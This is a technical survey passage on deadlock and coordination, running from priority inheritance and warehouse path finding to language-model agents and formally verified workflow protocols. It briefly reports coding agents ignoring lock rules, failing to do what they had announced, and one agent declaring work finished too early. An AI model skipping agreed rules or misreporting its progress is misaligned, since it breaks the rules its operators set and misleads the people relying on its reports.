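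Inheritance shortens High's wait, but High must still wait until Low no longer needs D. It does not break a circular wait, since two agents that wait for each other would end up with the same rank. Like deadlock detection, it also cannot handle waits that no lock table records.

### Robots that push each other aside

On a warehouse floor, each patch of ground is a resource, and a robot standing on it is its holder. *Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding* (Okumura, Machida and colleagues, 2019) used priority inheritance to move such robots. Multi-agent path finding is the problem of bringing many agents to their destinations without collisions. In the standard form, the floor is a grid, and at each time step a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. Two robots may never occupy the same cell or swap places.

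Their method, PIBT (priority inheritance with backtracking), plans a single step at a time:

1. Every robot has a different priority. The robots choose their next cells in order, starting with the highest.
2. A robot tries the cell nearest to its goal first, then the next nearest, and so on. It skips cells that others have claimed and moves that would swap two robots.
3. If another robot that has not yet chosen stands on the cell, that robot inherits the priority and must choose immediately.
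4. If the robot in the way finds a cell to go to, it returns "valid" and the robot behind it may move. If it finds none, it stays where it is and returns "invalid", and the robot behind it tries its next choice. This is the backtracking.

Suppose robots X, Y and Z stand in a row on cells 1, 2 and 3. Cell 3 is a dead end, and a free cell, 4, lies below cell 2. X has the highest priority and its goal is cell 2. Y's goal is cell 3, and Z's goal is somewhere to the left of X.

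| Robot | Cell it tries | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | Y is there and inherits X's priority |
| Y | 3 | Z is there and inherits the priority in turn |
| Z | 2 and 3 | X has claimed 2 and Y has claimed 3, so Z stays and returns "invalid" |
| Y | 4 | The cell is free, so Y claims it and returns "valid" |
| X | 2 | X may move |

X then moves to 2 while Y moves to 4 and Z waits. This takes Y away from its goal, but Y will eventually get priority, because a robot's priority rises with every step until it reaches its goal and then drops.

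*winPIBT* (Okumura, Tamura and Défago, 2019) states that the robot with the highest priority can always push its way onto a neighbouring cell if that cell and its own lie on a common loop of at least three cells. The pushes pass from robot to robot round the loop until they reach an empty cell. If there is none, every robot on the loop moves forward one place, and the last one enters the cell that the first has just left.

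If every pair of neighbouring cells lies on such a loop, every robot reaches its goal within d × n time steps, where d is the greatest distance between any two cells and n is the number of robots. The robot with the highest priority moves closer to its goal with each step and arrives within d steps. Its priority then drops, and another robot has the highest priority. On an empty grid of 20 by 20 cells, d is 38, so 100 robots need at most 3,800 steps. The theorem does not guarantee that all the robots will be at their goals at the same time, because a passing robot may push another off its goal. This matters little in a warehouse, where robots get a new task each time they arrive.

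The condition on loops is a real restriction. The example has no loops, and X got through only because cell 4 happened to be free. If a shelf stood there, Y and Z would have nowhere to go. X would have to back out to let them pass, but it always ranks waiting above moving away from its goal, so all three would stand still forever. *Deadlock-Free Method for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery Problem* (2022) describes such cases. The priorities of the stuck robots all rise at the same rate, so their order never changes and the robots stay stuck.

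PIBT also assumes that a robot can leave its cell in one step, but many real robots must first turn. In *Enhancing PIBT via Multi-Action Operations*, Yukhnevich and Andreychuk (2025) therefore let each robot choose among short sequences of turns, moves and waits. With sequences of three actions, the highest-priority robot gets one cell closer to its goal within three steps if the map has the necessary loops. Their program computed the next action for 10,000 robots in under 100 milliseconds.

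PIBT can still fail on maps without those loops. In the tests of *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026), a version of PIBT for turning robots failed more often on a map with random obstacles as the number of robots grew, because of deadlocks and livelocks. An extended version solved every instance. Large robots are also difficult for PIBT, because one may need several others to make way at once, and PIBT considers only paths that collide with a single robot. *Planning over MAPF Agent Dependencies via Multi-Dependency PIBT* (2026) removes this limit and reports large gains for large robots but hardly any for small ones.

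The method is popular partly because it works for large, dense groups of agents. *MAPF-HD* (2025) cites runs in which 2,000 to 12,000 robots filled 90% of the map's cells. *GuardPIBT* (2026), which adds guidance from a neural network, brought a million simulated agents to their goals in a three-dimensional space in about 995 seconds without a collision.

### Learned policies inside PIBT

A learned path-finding policy takes a robot's surroundings as input and assigns a probability to each of five actions (four moves and waiting). Two robots can choose the same cell, so developers add a shield, an enforcement layer that checks each chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The simplest shield makes every robot that would collide wait instead. A waiting robot may block another, so the shield has to check again and may stop more robots. At the next step, the policies are likely to choose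 the same actions again, which leaves the robots stuck.

In *Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search*, Veerapaneni, Wang and colleagues (2024) noticed that making both robots wait when they want the same cell discards most of what the policy has computed, since one could take the cell while the other makes its second choice. Their collision shield, CS-PIBT, converts each robot's probabilities into a ranked list of all five actions and gives the lists to PIBT, which normally ranks actions by distance to the goal. PIBT then settles the conflicts by priority, inheritance and backtracking. This prevents collisions whatever the policy proposes, because in the worst case all robots wait.

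They tested it on a 32 by 32 grid with 10% obstacles, using two policies. One was MAGAT, a published network in which nearby robots exchange messages. The other was a much smaller network without messages, which they trained on the test map itself. The table gives the share of runs in which all robots reached their goals. A dash means the method had already failed completely with fewer robots.

| Robots | MAGAT, simple shield | MAGAT, CS-PIBT | Small network, simple shield | Small network, CS-PIBT | PIBT without a policy |
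|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 100% | 0% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 42% | 97% | – | 88% | 98% |
| 200 | 0% | 59% | – | 59% | 83% |
| 300 | – | 0% | – | 0% | 55% |

The networks were the same in both conditions, so the shield accounts for the whole improvement. It took only 0.05 milliseconds per step for 200 robots in the faster of two implementations. But plain PIBT, which involves no learning, did better than either policy with 100 or more robots. PIBT relies on exact distances to the goal, however, and it failed completely when Veerapaneni and colleagues distorted these by up to 10%. MAGAT was unaffected because it does not use them. The researchers expect learned policies to be most useful where exact distances are unavailable, for example when robots know only part of the map.

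How CS-PIBT ranks the actions mattered a great deal. Always trying the most probable action first led to livelocks in which two robots moved back and forth between the same few cells. Drawing the order at random, in proportion to the probabilities, worked much better. If a policy gives "up" 55% and "down" 45%, the robot tries "down" first almost half the time, so it has a chance to break out of the livelock.

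CS-PIBT keeps PIBT's safety guarantee but loses its liveness guarantee that every robot reaches its goal. That guarantee assumes that the highest-priority robot always tries to get closer to its goal, but a learned policy may send it elsewhere, and its priority does not correct that. Veerapaneni and colleagues regain a guarantee by placing the policy and CS-PIBT inside LaCAM, a search program that tries different joint moves and backs out of dead ends. Given enough time and memory, LaCAM finds a solution if there is one. With LaCAM, the small network solved 89% of the runs with 300 robots, but this setup requires a central program that plans for all robots.

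In *Work Smarter Not Harder* (2024), Veerapaneni, Jakobsson and colleagues trained a policy in about four minutes that, with CS-PIBT, clearly outperformed a leading policy that had taken 20 hours to train. They cautioned that their results closely followed those of plain PIBT, and that a policy that simply prefers the shortest way to the goal would behave exactly like PIBT when used inside CS-PIBT. They therefore recommended always including plain PIBT in the comparison. Most of the remaining failures involved robots that had stopped at their goals and blocked others, or crowds at bottlenecks, and avoiding these requires planning many steps ahead.

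Newer policies still benefit from CS-PIBT. In *Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Suzuki and Okumura (2026) ran ten policies on 2,800 problems with and without CS-PIBT, and all ten did better with it. The weakest policy went from solving 37.4% of the problems to 80.1%, and the strongest from 85.6% to 94.9%. In a run with 100,000 robots, the strongest policy brought 99.7% of them to their goals. Each step took about 8 seconds, most of it spent in a slow implementation of CS-PIBT.

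Overriding a policy's actions can also worsen its performance. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) reports that one large policy did worse with CS-PIBT in mazes with few robots. A likely reason is that the replacement actions lead to situations the policy did not meet in training. Suzuki and Okumura also use CS-PIBT during part of training, so their policies learn from the moves it allows.

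*Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) adds a rule against livelock. When CS-PIBT proposes an arrangement of the robots that has already occurred, the program forbids one of the actions responsible and gets another proposal before any robot moves. The rule requires a record of past arrangements, but it can be applied without knowing how the policy works.

In these experiments, the coordinating program sets the priorities itself, using distances or arrivals it can observe. A robot therefore cannot gain priority by exaggerating its urgency, as it could if priorities depended on what agents report.

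### Fixed priorities at a crossing

Cars at a crossing cannot dodge each other as warehouse robots can. Each car follows a fixed path and moves only forwards, so the only decision left is which car goes first wherever two paths meet. *Priority-based coordination of mobile robots* (Gregoire, 2014) represents these decisions as a priority graph, in which an arrow from robot i to robot j means that i goes first. To respect the arrow, j must never advance so far that i could no longer pass ahead of it without a collision.

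Gregoire calls a priority graph feasible if the robots can all get through the crossing while respecting it. Every graph without a cycle is feasible, because the robots can cross one at a time, each after all those with priority over it. If robot 1 goes before 2, 2 before 3 and 3 before 1, and their paths meet close together, each robot ends up blocked by another and none can get through. If the meeting points are far enough apart, the same cycle is harmless, because each robot can clear one conflict before it reaches the other. A graph is feasible if and only if, for each of its cycles, no arrangement of the robots would violate all the priorities in that cycle at once.

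His main theorem on deadlock is that if the graph is feasible, the robots can all get through from every arrangement that respects it. As long as they keep to the priorities, they cannot deadlock, whatever their speeds and however often they brake. It is therefore enough to check the graph once, before any robot enters the crossing.

Many earlier systems reserved an exact time slot in the crossing for each vehicle, so a car that braked for a pedestrian broke the plan. Under a priority graph, the cars behind it wait and the plan still holds. A learned policy can then choose the speed, provided that a reliable mechanism stops the car before it violates a priority. However, the theorem guarantees only that a way through exists, so a car that stops for no reason and never moves again still blocks every car that has to wait for it.

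## How agents behave when the rules are only instructions

A car at Gregoire's crossing needs a mechanism that stops it before it violates a priority. Many language-model agents have no mechanism that stops them from breaking a rule. Their developers only write the rules into the prompt, the text a model receives before it acts.

### Language models as dining philosophers

In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had language models play the dining philosophers. Each philosopher is a separate agent, and all run the same model. At every step an agent takes its left fork, takes its right fork, releases what it holds, or waits. It knows only what it holds and whether its two forks are free. When an agent gets both forks, it eats, the program puts the forks back, and the agent is immediately hungry again. The prompt contains a warning about deadlock and instructions to coordinate, to eat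 as many meals as possible as a group, and to share them fairly, but no rule for doing so.

In simultaneous mode, all the agents choose at once. In sequential mode, they choose one after another, and each knows the results of earlier moves. The table shows the share of episodes (runs of up to 30 steps) with five philosophers that ended in deadlock. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of true rates that fit the sample.

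| Model | Episodes per mode | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 20 | 25.0% [11.2–46.9] | 0% [0–16.1] |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 20 | 55.0% [34.2–74.2] | 60.0% [38.7–78.1] |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 20 | 70.0% [48.1–85.5] | 25.0% [11.2–46.9] |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 30 | 76.7% [59.1–88.2] | 0% [0–11.4] |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 30 | 90.0% [74.4–96.5] | 0% [0–11.4] |
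| Random moves | 30 | 13.3% [5.3–29.7] | 0% [0–11.4] |

In simultaneous mode, random play deadlocked less often than any of the models did. GPT-5.2's interval overlaps with that of random play, so the model may be no worse, but the other four are clearly worse.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute this to the similarity of the agents' reasoning. In one episode with three copies of GPT-5.2, every agent noticed that both its forks were free, decided that a consistent order would help, and took its right fork. Each was then waiting for a fork that another held. The agents were right that a consistent order helps, but it must be a global order of the forks, and "right before left" is not one. Agents that move at random seldom all reach for the same side.

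In sequential mode, an episode also counts as a deadlock if nobody makes progress for a set number of steps. Almost all of the deadlocks in Claude's 60% rate were such timeouts. Its agents waited in about 36% of their moves, compared with 11% for Gemini, and otherwise mostly reached for forks they could not get. The philosophers were not waiting on each other in a circle, so a move or two by the right one would have ended the stall. Under the stricter definition of deadlock, Claude's rate in this mode would be far lower.

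### What reduced the deadlocks

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried to bring down Gemini's 90%, always in simultaneous mode.

| Change | Episodes | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90.0% [74.4–96.5] | 0.146 |
| Instruction on which fork to take first | 20 | 0% [0–16.1] | 0.733 |
| Instruction to hold back sometimes | 20 | 0% [0–16.1] | 0.275 |
| Instruction to predict the neighbours' moves | 20 | 5.0% [0.9–23.6] | 0.585 |
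| One round of messages | 30 | 86.7% [70.3–94.7] | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% [0–16.1] | 0.557 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 20 | 90.0% [69.9–97.2] | 0.272 |
| Ten philosophers | 30 | 10.0% [3.5–25.6] | 1.111 |

The instruction on fork order tells even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered philosophers to take the left. This prevents deadlock if everyone obeys, because a deadlock would require all five to hold the fork on the same side. The rule suits a round table and tells each agent directly which fork to take first. A coding agent under a global order has a harder task, because it must apply the order to files and databases that it discovers as it works.

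All 20 episodes with this instruction had the same throughput and fairness scores, which suggests that Gemini followed the rule exactly. It also means that the episodes tested the rule in few different situations. The fairness score was the lowest of all the conditions with five philosophers. Ordering prevents a circular wait but not starvation, and the program always gave a contested fork to the lower-numbered philosopher.

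With a single round of messages, Gemini barely improved and GPT-5.2's deadlock rate rose from 25% to 65%. An agent's message reached its neighbours only after the sender had moved, and in the early tests agents did what they had announced only 29% to 44% of the time. With three rounds, agents exchange plans three times before anyone moves, which gives them time to settle on different roles but takes four to five times as many calls to the model.

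The improvement with ten philosophers probably has little to do with coordination. Random play also improved, from 13.3% to 0%, because ten agents are less likely than five to all end up holding one fork each.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested the instructions and the longer exchanges only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they chose because it had the most room to improve. Zero deadlocks in 20 episodes is compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to 16%. The result still shows that a weak performer can follow a good rule that it does not find by itself.

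### Cursor's shared lock file

In DPBench, the program enforces mutual exclusion, so no agent can take a fork that another holds. In the first of Lin's multi-agent experiments at Cursor, mutual exclusion depended on the agents themselves. Agents of equal rank used a shared file to see what the others were doing, claim tasks and record their progress, and they were supposed to lock the file before changing it.

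Besides holding locks too long or forgetting them, agents tried to take locks they already had, and some changed the file without locking it at all. If even one agent skips the lock, the others lose their protection, however carefully they behave. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases*, a longer account of the project, that more prompting did not help. The agents also had a tool for waiting until another agent had finished, but they rarely used it. Waiting for locks took up most of the agents' time, so twenty of them did the work of only two or three.

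Cursor then replaced the locks with optimistic concurrency control. Agents could read the file freely, and the system rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent read it. The check did not depend on an agent's memory, and an agent could no longer block the others by forgetting to release a lock. This was simpler and more robust, but it did not settle who would take on difficult tasks, and the agents still avoided them and made small, safe changes.

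The next step was to separate planners, which create tasks, from workers, which carry them out. Some versions failed. One kept waiting for its slowest worker, and in another a single agent had so many duties that it paused at random and declared the work finished too early. In the final design, a planner divides the goal into tasks and can pass parts of it to subplanners. Each worker has its own copy of the code, does not communicate with other workers, and reports to its planner when it finishes. Workers therefore do not need to lock a shared file while they think, and conflicts arise only when they merge their changes.

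Cursor had also added an integrator to check and merge everyone's work, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. The system peaked at about 1,000 commits (recorded changes to the code) per hour, partly because Cursor accepted a small, steady rate of errors. When it required every commit to be entirely correct, a single typo could stop the system because many agents rushed to fix it and interfered with each other. A later swarm reached 1,000 commits per second, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, and Cursor built its own version-control system because Git could not keep up.

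Lin gives no counts of the lock failures and no controlled comparison of the designs. In a smaller-scale comparison, *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gave teams of up to five agents 20 programming tasks, and either assigned the tasks beforehand or let the agents choose. Teams that chose their own tasks overwrote each other's files and started tasks before the work they depended on was ready. They had a median of 19 failed tests, against 4 for teams with assigned tasks, and typically took longer than a single agent working alone. However, teams with assigned tasks had to wait longer for their slowest member.

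*Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) found a similar difference when agents worked from a shared graph of tasks. With the graph, two agents wrote to the same function at the same time about once per trial, compared with 8.5 times in teams with a leader and 11.5 in teams without one.

Git enforced the claims of Carlini's 16 agents, but they still got in each other's way when they all hit the same bug while compiling the Linux kernel. Instead of adding a rule, Carlini had GCC, an established compiler, build most of the kernel and left a random selection of files to the agents' own compiler. Each agent then hit different bugs and could work on them separately.

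### Conflicts between pull requests

Cursor's agents worked inside one company's system. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) studied conflicts in public projects. It examined 33,596 pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project) that five kinds of coding agent submitted to 2,807 repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. In 40.2% of the repositories, at least two of these requests were open at the same time.

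Xu and colleagues drew 747 pairs of such overlapping requests, each pair from a different repository, and tried to merge the two requests in each pair with Git. They could evaluate 716 pairs. Git reported a textual conflict in 19.8% of the pairs whose requests came from the same type of agent (119 of 601, interval 16.8–23.2%) and in 41.7% of the pairs from two different types (48 of 115, interval 33.1–50.9%). About 42% of the reported conflicts involved more than competing edits to the same lines, because one agent had deleted a file that the other had changed or both had created the same file with different contents.

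These results don't establish that different types of agent coordinate worse, because mixed pairs made up only 0.5% of overlapping pairs and occurred in just 122 repositories, which may differ from the rest in other ways. Some developers may also have asked two agents for rival solutions to the same problem, which would be expected to conflict. Xu and colleagues did not examine what instructions the agents had, so the figures measure how often uncoordinated work conflicts, not how well agents follow a rule.

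Textual conflicts are also less dangerous than conflicts Git doesn't detect, because Git stops the merge and someone has to resolve them. Two changes can merge cleanly and still fail together, for example if one agent adds a required input to a function and the other calls the function without it. The study did not count these cases.

### Newer models

The models in DPBench all date from 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on newer ones. The closest recent evidence comes from *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). The study gave two agents separate requests for the same software and tested whether the combined code satisfied both. In *contradictory* tasks, both agents must change the same code, and combining their separate solutions fails, although a joint solution exists. In *complementary* tasks,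 the two parts must fit together, so the agents need to agree on details such as a function's name and output.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the following success rates on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks:

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
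| Two at once, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, told to announce and reconcile each change | 22% | 71% |
| Two at once, with messages and the other's request | 56% | 83% |

The instruction to announce and reconcile changes is a coordination rule stated only in words. On contradictory tasks, agents given this instruction scored only six percentage points higher than agents unaware of each other. They scored 32% when they had separate inboxes instead of a shared message file. Results were similar for six combinations of three other recent models with two agent programs. Their average score on contradictory tasks fell from 60% with one agent to 19% with two agents unaware of each other, and returned to 60% when the agents took turns.

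*CooperBench* (2026), an earlier test with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found that agents' messages were often vague or wrong. In the newer study, 88% of the conversations about contradictory tasks dealt with the code in dispute. But the agents never read about a third of the messages they received, and they read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. A pair that agreed on a correct design could still fail because each agent left the merging to the other, or because both avoided the disputed code.

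Mediratta and colleagues chose tasks that require coordination, so their results do not show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary work. The models could usually do the programming when a single agent worked alone, so much of the difficulty came from dividing the work between two agents.

### What an instruction can and cannot promise

An instruction can give identical agents different roles, which they have trouble working out independently. It takes almost no effort to add, and DPBench shows that it can make a large difference when the rule is simple and tells each agent exactly what to do. The instruction to announce and reconcile changes worked less well, perhaps because it left the agents to decide when to check for messages and how to handle disagreements.

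The proof that a fixed order prevents deadlock assumes that agents always follow the order, but instructions can't guarantee that they will. In DPBench, at least two of the five philosophers have to break the seating rule before a circle can form. With the rule "take R before D", one violation can be enough, because if B takes D first while A holds R, both can be stuck. If twenty agents each take 50 locks a day and follow the rule 999 times out of 1,000, they will break it once a day on average. Most violations will do no harm, because the timing also has to be unlucky, but more agents and more locks make a deadlock more likely.

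Better prompts can reduce lapses, but Cursor's experience with locks shows that they do not always do so. It is more dependable to have a program do some of the work that the instruction leaves to the agent. In *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents recorded their agreements about code in a fixed format, so that the surrounding program could check each submission against them and reject clear mismatches. Their share of tests passed was on average 28.2% higher than that of teams that had the same division of tasks but exchanged free-form messages. A program can also reject forbidden requests for locks and messages. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports deadlock or livelock in 8.8% of runs with such a monitor, compared with 21.1% with prompts alone.

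## Protocols designed or checked before the agents run

A monitor that rejects forbidden requests helps only if agents that make only permitted requests cannot deadlock. Nobody can predict what a language model will answer, but a designer can still prove that the protocol around it is free of deadlock. The proof assumes that each call to the model may return any value of an agreed type, and shows that no such value can leave the agents waiting for each other forever. The designer can derive every agent's program from a single description of the whole system, or write the programs separately and have a computer search all their possible runs for a deadlock.

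### One description for all agents

Agents that exchange messages can deadlock even without locks, because an agent may wait for a message that nobody will send. Programmers who write each agent separately must ensure that every receive has a matching send, in every branch of every program. In choreographic programming, the programmer instead writes one program, a choreography, whose instructions describe whole exchanges, such as "the customer sends its bank details to the shop". A compiler then produces a program for each participant, a step called projection. The customer's program gets the sending half of the exchange and the shop's program gets the receiving half, so neither half can be missing.

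This is harder when one agent's choice determines what another must do. Qin, Peressotti and Montesi (2026), in *Mech*, give the example of a shop that decides whether a customer must pay, will be reimbursed or needs no invoice. The customer has to wait for an invoice in the first case, send its bank details in the second and stop in the third, but only the shop knows which case applies. The choreography has the shop send the customer the label PAY, REIMBURSE or SKIP. Without the label, the customer might wait for an invoice that never comes.

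Multiparty session types use the same idea to check programs. A global type specifies the order of messages among all participants, projection turns it into a local type for each one, and a type checker compares each participant's program with its local type. Li, Hou and Yoshida (2026), in *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models*, show why the participants' programs have to change together, using an example in which two clients send updates of a shared model to an aggregator. If a programmer changes the aggregator so that it no longer accepts updates from one client, but doesn't change that client, the system can deadlock.

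Neither method carries over directly to language models. A type checker cannot check a model's behaviour, and projection can fail. In *Denotational reasoning for asynchronous multiparty session types* (2026), for example, projection is a partial function, so some global descriptions have no projection. This can happen when a participant would have to behave differently in two branches but has no way to learn which one applies. A person can then rewrite the description, but this is less practical if a language model writes it while the system is running.

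### A workflow with unpredictable steps

Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, designed a language in which projection always works. It builds on message sequence charts, a standard notation that draws a vertical line for each participant and an arrow for each message. Besides the empty workflow, the language has five constructs:

- **msg A(x) → B(y)**: A sends x, and B stores it as y.
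- **act A: y = f(x)**: A performs a step of its own. It may be a call to a language model, the use of a tool or a decision by a person. The theory treats f as opaque and assumes only that its result has the right type.
- **P₁; P₂**: one part of the workflow follows another.
- **if c@B**: agent B, the owner of the choice, decides which of two branches the workflow takes.
- **while c@B**: agent B decides whether to repeat a part of the workflow or leave the loop.

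Their first example has four agents: a Planner, a Reviewer (who is human), an Executor and an Orchestrator. The whole workflow is as follows:

1. The Planner makes a plan and decides whether it needs a review.
2. If it does, the Planner sends the plan to the Reviewer, who writes a critique and sends it to the Orchestrator. If not, the Planner records that there was no review.
3. The Planner sends the plan to the Executor.
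4. The Executor carries out the plan and sends the result to the Orchestrator.
5. The Orchestrator writes a summary from the result and the critique. Until a critique arrives, it has the words "no review" in its place.

Projection goes through the workflow once for each agent to produce that agent's program. A message becomes a send in the sender's program and a receive in the receiver's, and is omitted from the others. An action appears only in the program of the agent that performs it. At a choice, the agent that owns it sends the outcome to every other agent that appears in either branch. Each of these agents waits for this control message before continuing with its own part of the chosen branch. Agents that appear in neither branch skip the choice.

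Step 2 contains the only choice. The Reviewer and the Orchestrator appear in one of its branches and the Executor in neither, so the Planner sends two control messages:

| Agent | Program after projection |
|---|---|
| Planner | Make the plan. If it needs a review, send "yes" to the Reviewer and the Orchestrator, then send the plan to the Reviewer. If not, send "no" to both and record that there was no review. In either case, send the plan to the Executor. |
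| Reviewer | Wait for "yes" or "no" from the Planner. If "yes", receive the plan, write a critique and send it to the Orchestrator. If "no", stop. |
| Executor | Receive the plan from the Planner, carry it out and send the result to the Orchestrator. |
| Orchestrator | Wait for "yes" or "no" from the Planner. If "yes", receive the critique from the Reviewer. In either case, then receive the result from the Executor and write the summary. |

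Without the control messages, an Orchestrator that processes whatever arrives first can receive a result before any critique. Suppose the Planner sends the plan to the Reviewer and immediately afterwards to the Executor, and the Executor finishes before the Reviewer has opened the plan. The Orchestrator cannot determine whether the Planner skipped the review or the critique is still on its way. If it goes ahead, the summary will read "no review" and the critique will arrive too late. If it always waits for a critique, it will wait forever whenever the Planner has skipped the review. The control message indicates whether the Orchestrator should wait.

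Some workflows need such control messages. Bollig and colleagues describe a loop in which A tosses a coin before each new round and B must take one step per round. Only A can see the coin, so B cannot know how many steps to take unless A tells it every time. These messages add traffic, since a loop that involves ten agents needs nine of them for each decision.

The example also shows that a deadlock-free workflow can still be unwise. The critique goes to the Orchestrator, and the Executor does not wait for it. If the plan is to delete a database, the Executor may delete it before the Reviewer has read the plan. A designer who wants approval first has to write that into the workflow, for instance by adding a message from the Reviewer to the Executor, and projection then preserves that order.

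### The theorem and what it leaves out

Write ⟦P⟧ for the set of complete runs of a workflow P, and ⟦D⟧ for the complete runs of the programs that projection derives from it. Let erase(M) be the run M without its control messages. Bollig and colleagues prove, for every workflow whose types are consistent:

- For every run M in ⟦P⟧ there is a run M′ in ⟦D⟧ such that erase(M′) = M.
- For every run M′ in ⟦D⟧, erase(M′) is in ⟦P⟧.

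The runs the agents can complete are therefore exactly the runs the workflow describes. The proof also rules out deadlock, in the sense that every partial run of the projected programs can be continued to completion.

In a workflow without choices, some agent can always move. If the statements are numbered in the order in which they appear, the agents involved in the lowest-numbered incomplete statement have finished all their earlier steps, so that statement is next for them. If an action is missing, the agent can perform it at once. The same is true of a send, because a channel can hold any number of messages. If only the receive is missing, the message is already in the channel and the agent can receive it. Like the proof for numbered locks, this argument depends on there being a lowest number. Control messages extend it to workflows with choices by making all the agents involved follow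 the same branch.

The full proof is harder because agents can be in different parts of the workflow at the same time. For example, the Executor may be at step 4 while the Reviewer is still at step 2. Bollig and colleagues show, in what they call the Zipper lemma, that agents can always complete the earlier part in a way that fits the work already done on the later part.

They checked all their results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. This area needs such checks, as Qin and colleagues showed when they formalised choreographic programming in Lean and found that the rules sketched in the field's textbook for one kind of choice allowed deadlocks.

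The theorem covers only runs that end. It assumes that the owner of each loop eventually leaves it and that every action returns a value. A model call that never returns blocks every agent that needs its result, and Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts to future work. They also do not claim that every scheduler gives each agent its turn. The theory does not address the quality of the plan, the critique or the summary.

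Bollig and colleagues implemented the language in a Python tool, ZipperGen, whose website promises freedom from deadlock only "for the coordination layer". The tool runs each projected program as ordinary code and calls the model only when the program reaches an action. The model's answer can determine which branch the program takes, but the model cannot skip a message or send it out of turn. The tool does not control what the model does inside an action, so two agents that edit the same file during their actions can still overwrite each other's work.

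The designer can prevent this by putting the two edits one after the other in the workflow, but that fixes their order in advance. The language is not well suited to a lock that goes to whichever agent asks first, because every receive must specify its sender. Qin, Peressotti and Montesi (2026) extended choreographic programming to such cases with the Nyarlathotep framework, and proved in Lean that the projected programs cannot deadlock. In their example, two clients compete for an inventory. The server accepts the first request it receives, works with that client, rejects the other and starts again. If both requests are waiting, either client can win, so one of them could lose every round. The server also needs a request from each client before it can begin a new round, and a client that never finishes its work with the inventory keeps the other out.

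### Workflows written by a model

Because projection works for every consistently typed workflow, a language model can write one at runtime without having to guard against deadlock. ZipperGen checks the syntax and types, projects the workflow and runs it. Bollig and colleagues tested this with six models from 2024 and 2025. Each had to split the calculation (2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3 / (3 − x) among three calculator agents, five times with x = 2 and five times with x = 3. For x = 3 the last term divides by zero, and the instructions defined the result of the whole expression as 0. When ZipperGen rejected a workflow, the model received the error message and could try again, for up to eight attempts in total.

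| Model | Runs | Accepted at first attempt | Accepted within eight attempts | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every accepted workflow ran to the end. None of GPT-4.1's ten workflows was rejected, but four gave the wrong answer. The faulty workflows replaced only the division by 0 instead of the whole expression, so they returned −10. As the theory predicts, the check rejected malformed workflows but accepted well-formed ones that did the wrong thing.

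### Searching for deadlocks before deployment

Projection suits work that someone can write down as one workflow. If agents need locks, or if their programs already exist, designers can check the programs instead. (They can also have a computer construct a coordinating program from a logical specification, as Bansal, Namjoshi and Sa'ar (2020), in *Synthesis of Coordination Programs from Linear Temporal Specifications*, do. But this needs a model of every agent as a process, and the problem is PSPACE-hard in the size of that model, which makes it very demanding for large systems.)

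In TraceFix, Xia and colleagues have a language model write the protocol and a conventional program look for its mistakes. It works in six steps:

1. **Topology.** From a description of the task, the model lists the agents, the shared resources and the message channels. For each channel it states who may send, who may receive and which labels the messages may carry. A program checks the list for errors such as a channel to an agent that does not exist.
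2. **Program.** The model writes a program for each agent in PlusCal, a notation for concurrent algorithms. It contains the sends, receives, lock requests and releases. Where an agent's decision is unpredictable, the program has an "either/or", for example "either approve or ask for a revision".
3. **Search.** A translator turns the PlusCal code into TLA+, a specification language, and the model checker TLC explores it. A state records where each agent is in its program, what each channel contains and who holds each lock. From the initial state, TLC computes every state that one further step can lead to, and continues until it finds no new ones. It follows both sides of every "either/or", even if a real model would almost always choose the same side.
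4. **Repair.** If TLC finds a violation, it outputs the exact sequence of steps that led there. The model uses this counterexample to correct the PlusCal programs, and TLC starts again.
5. **Prompts.** Once TLC finds no more violations, each agent gets its own program as part of its prompt.
6. **Monitoring.** While the agents run, a monitor rejects any message or lock request that the topology does not include.

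TLC checks that no two agents hold the same lock, that no deadlock is reachable, and that at the end no agent still holds a lock and no message remains unread. It does not check for livelock or starvation. Xia and colleagues deliberately left out liveness because a reviewer may be entitled to reject a paper any number of times, and requiring every run to end would rule out such a protocol.

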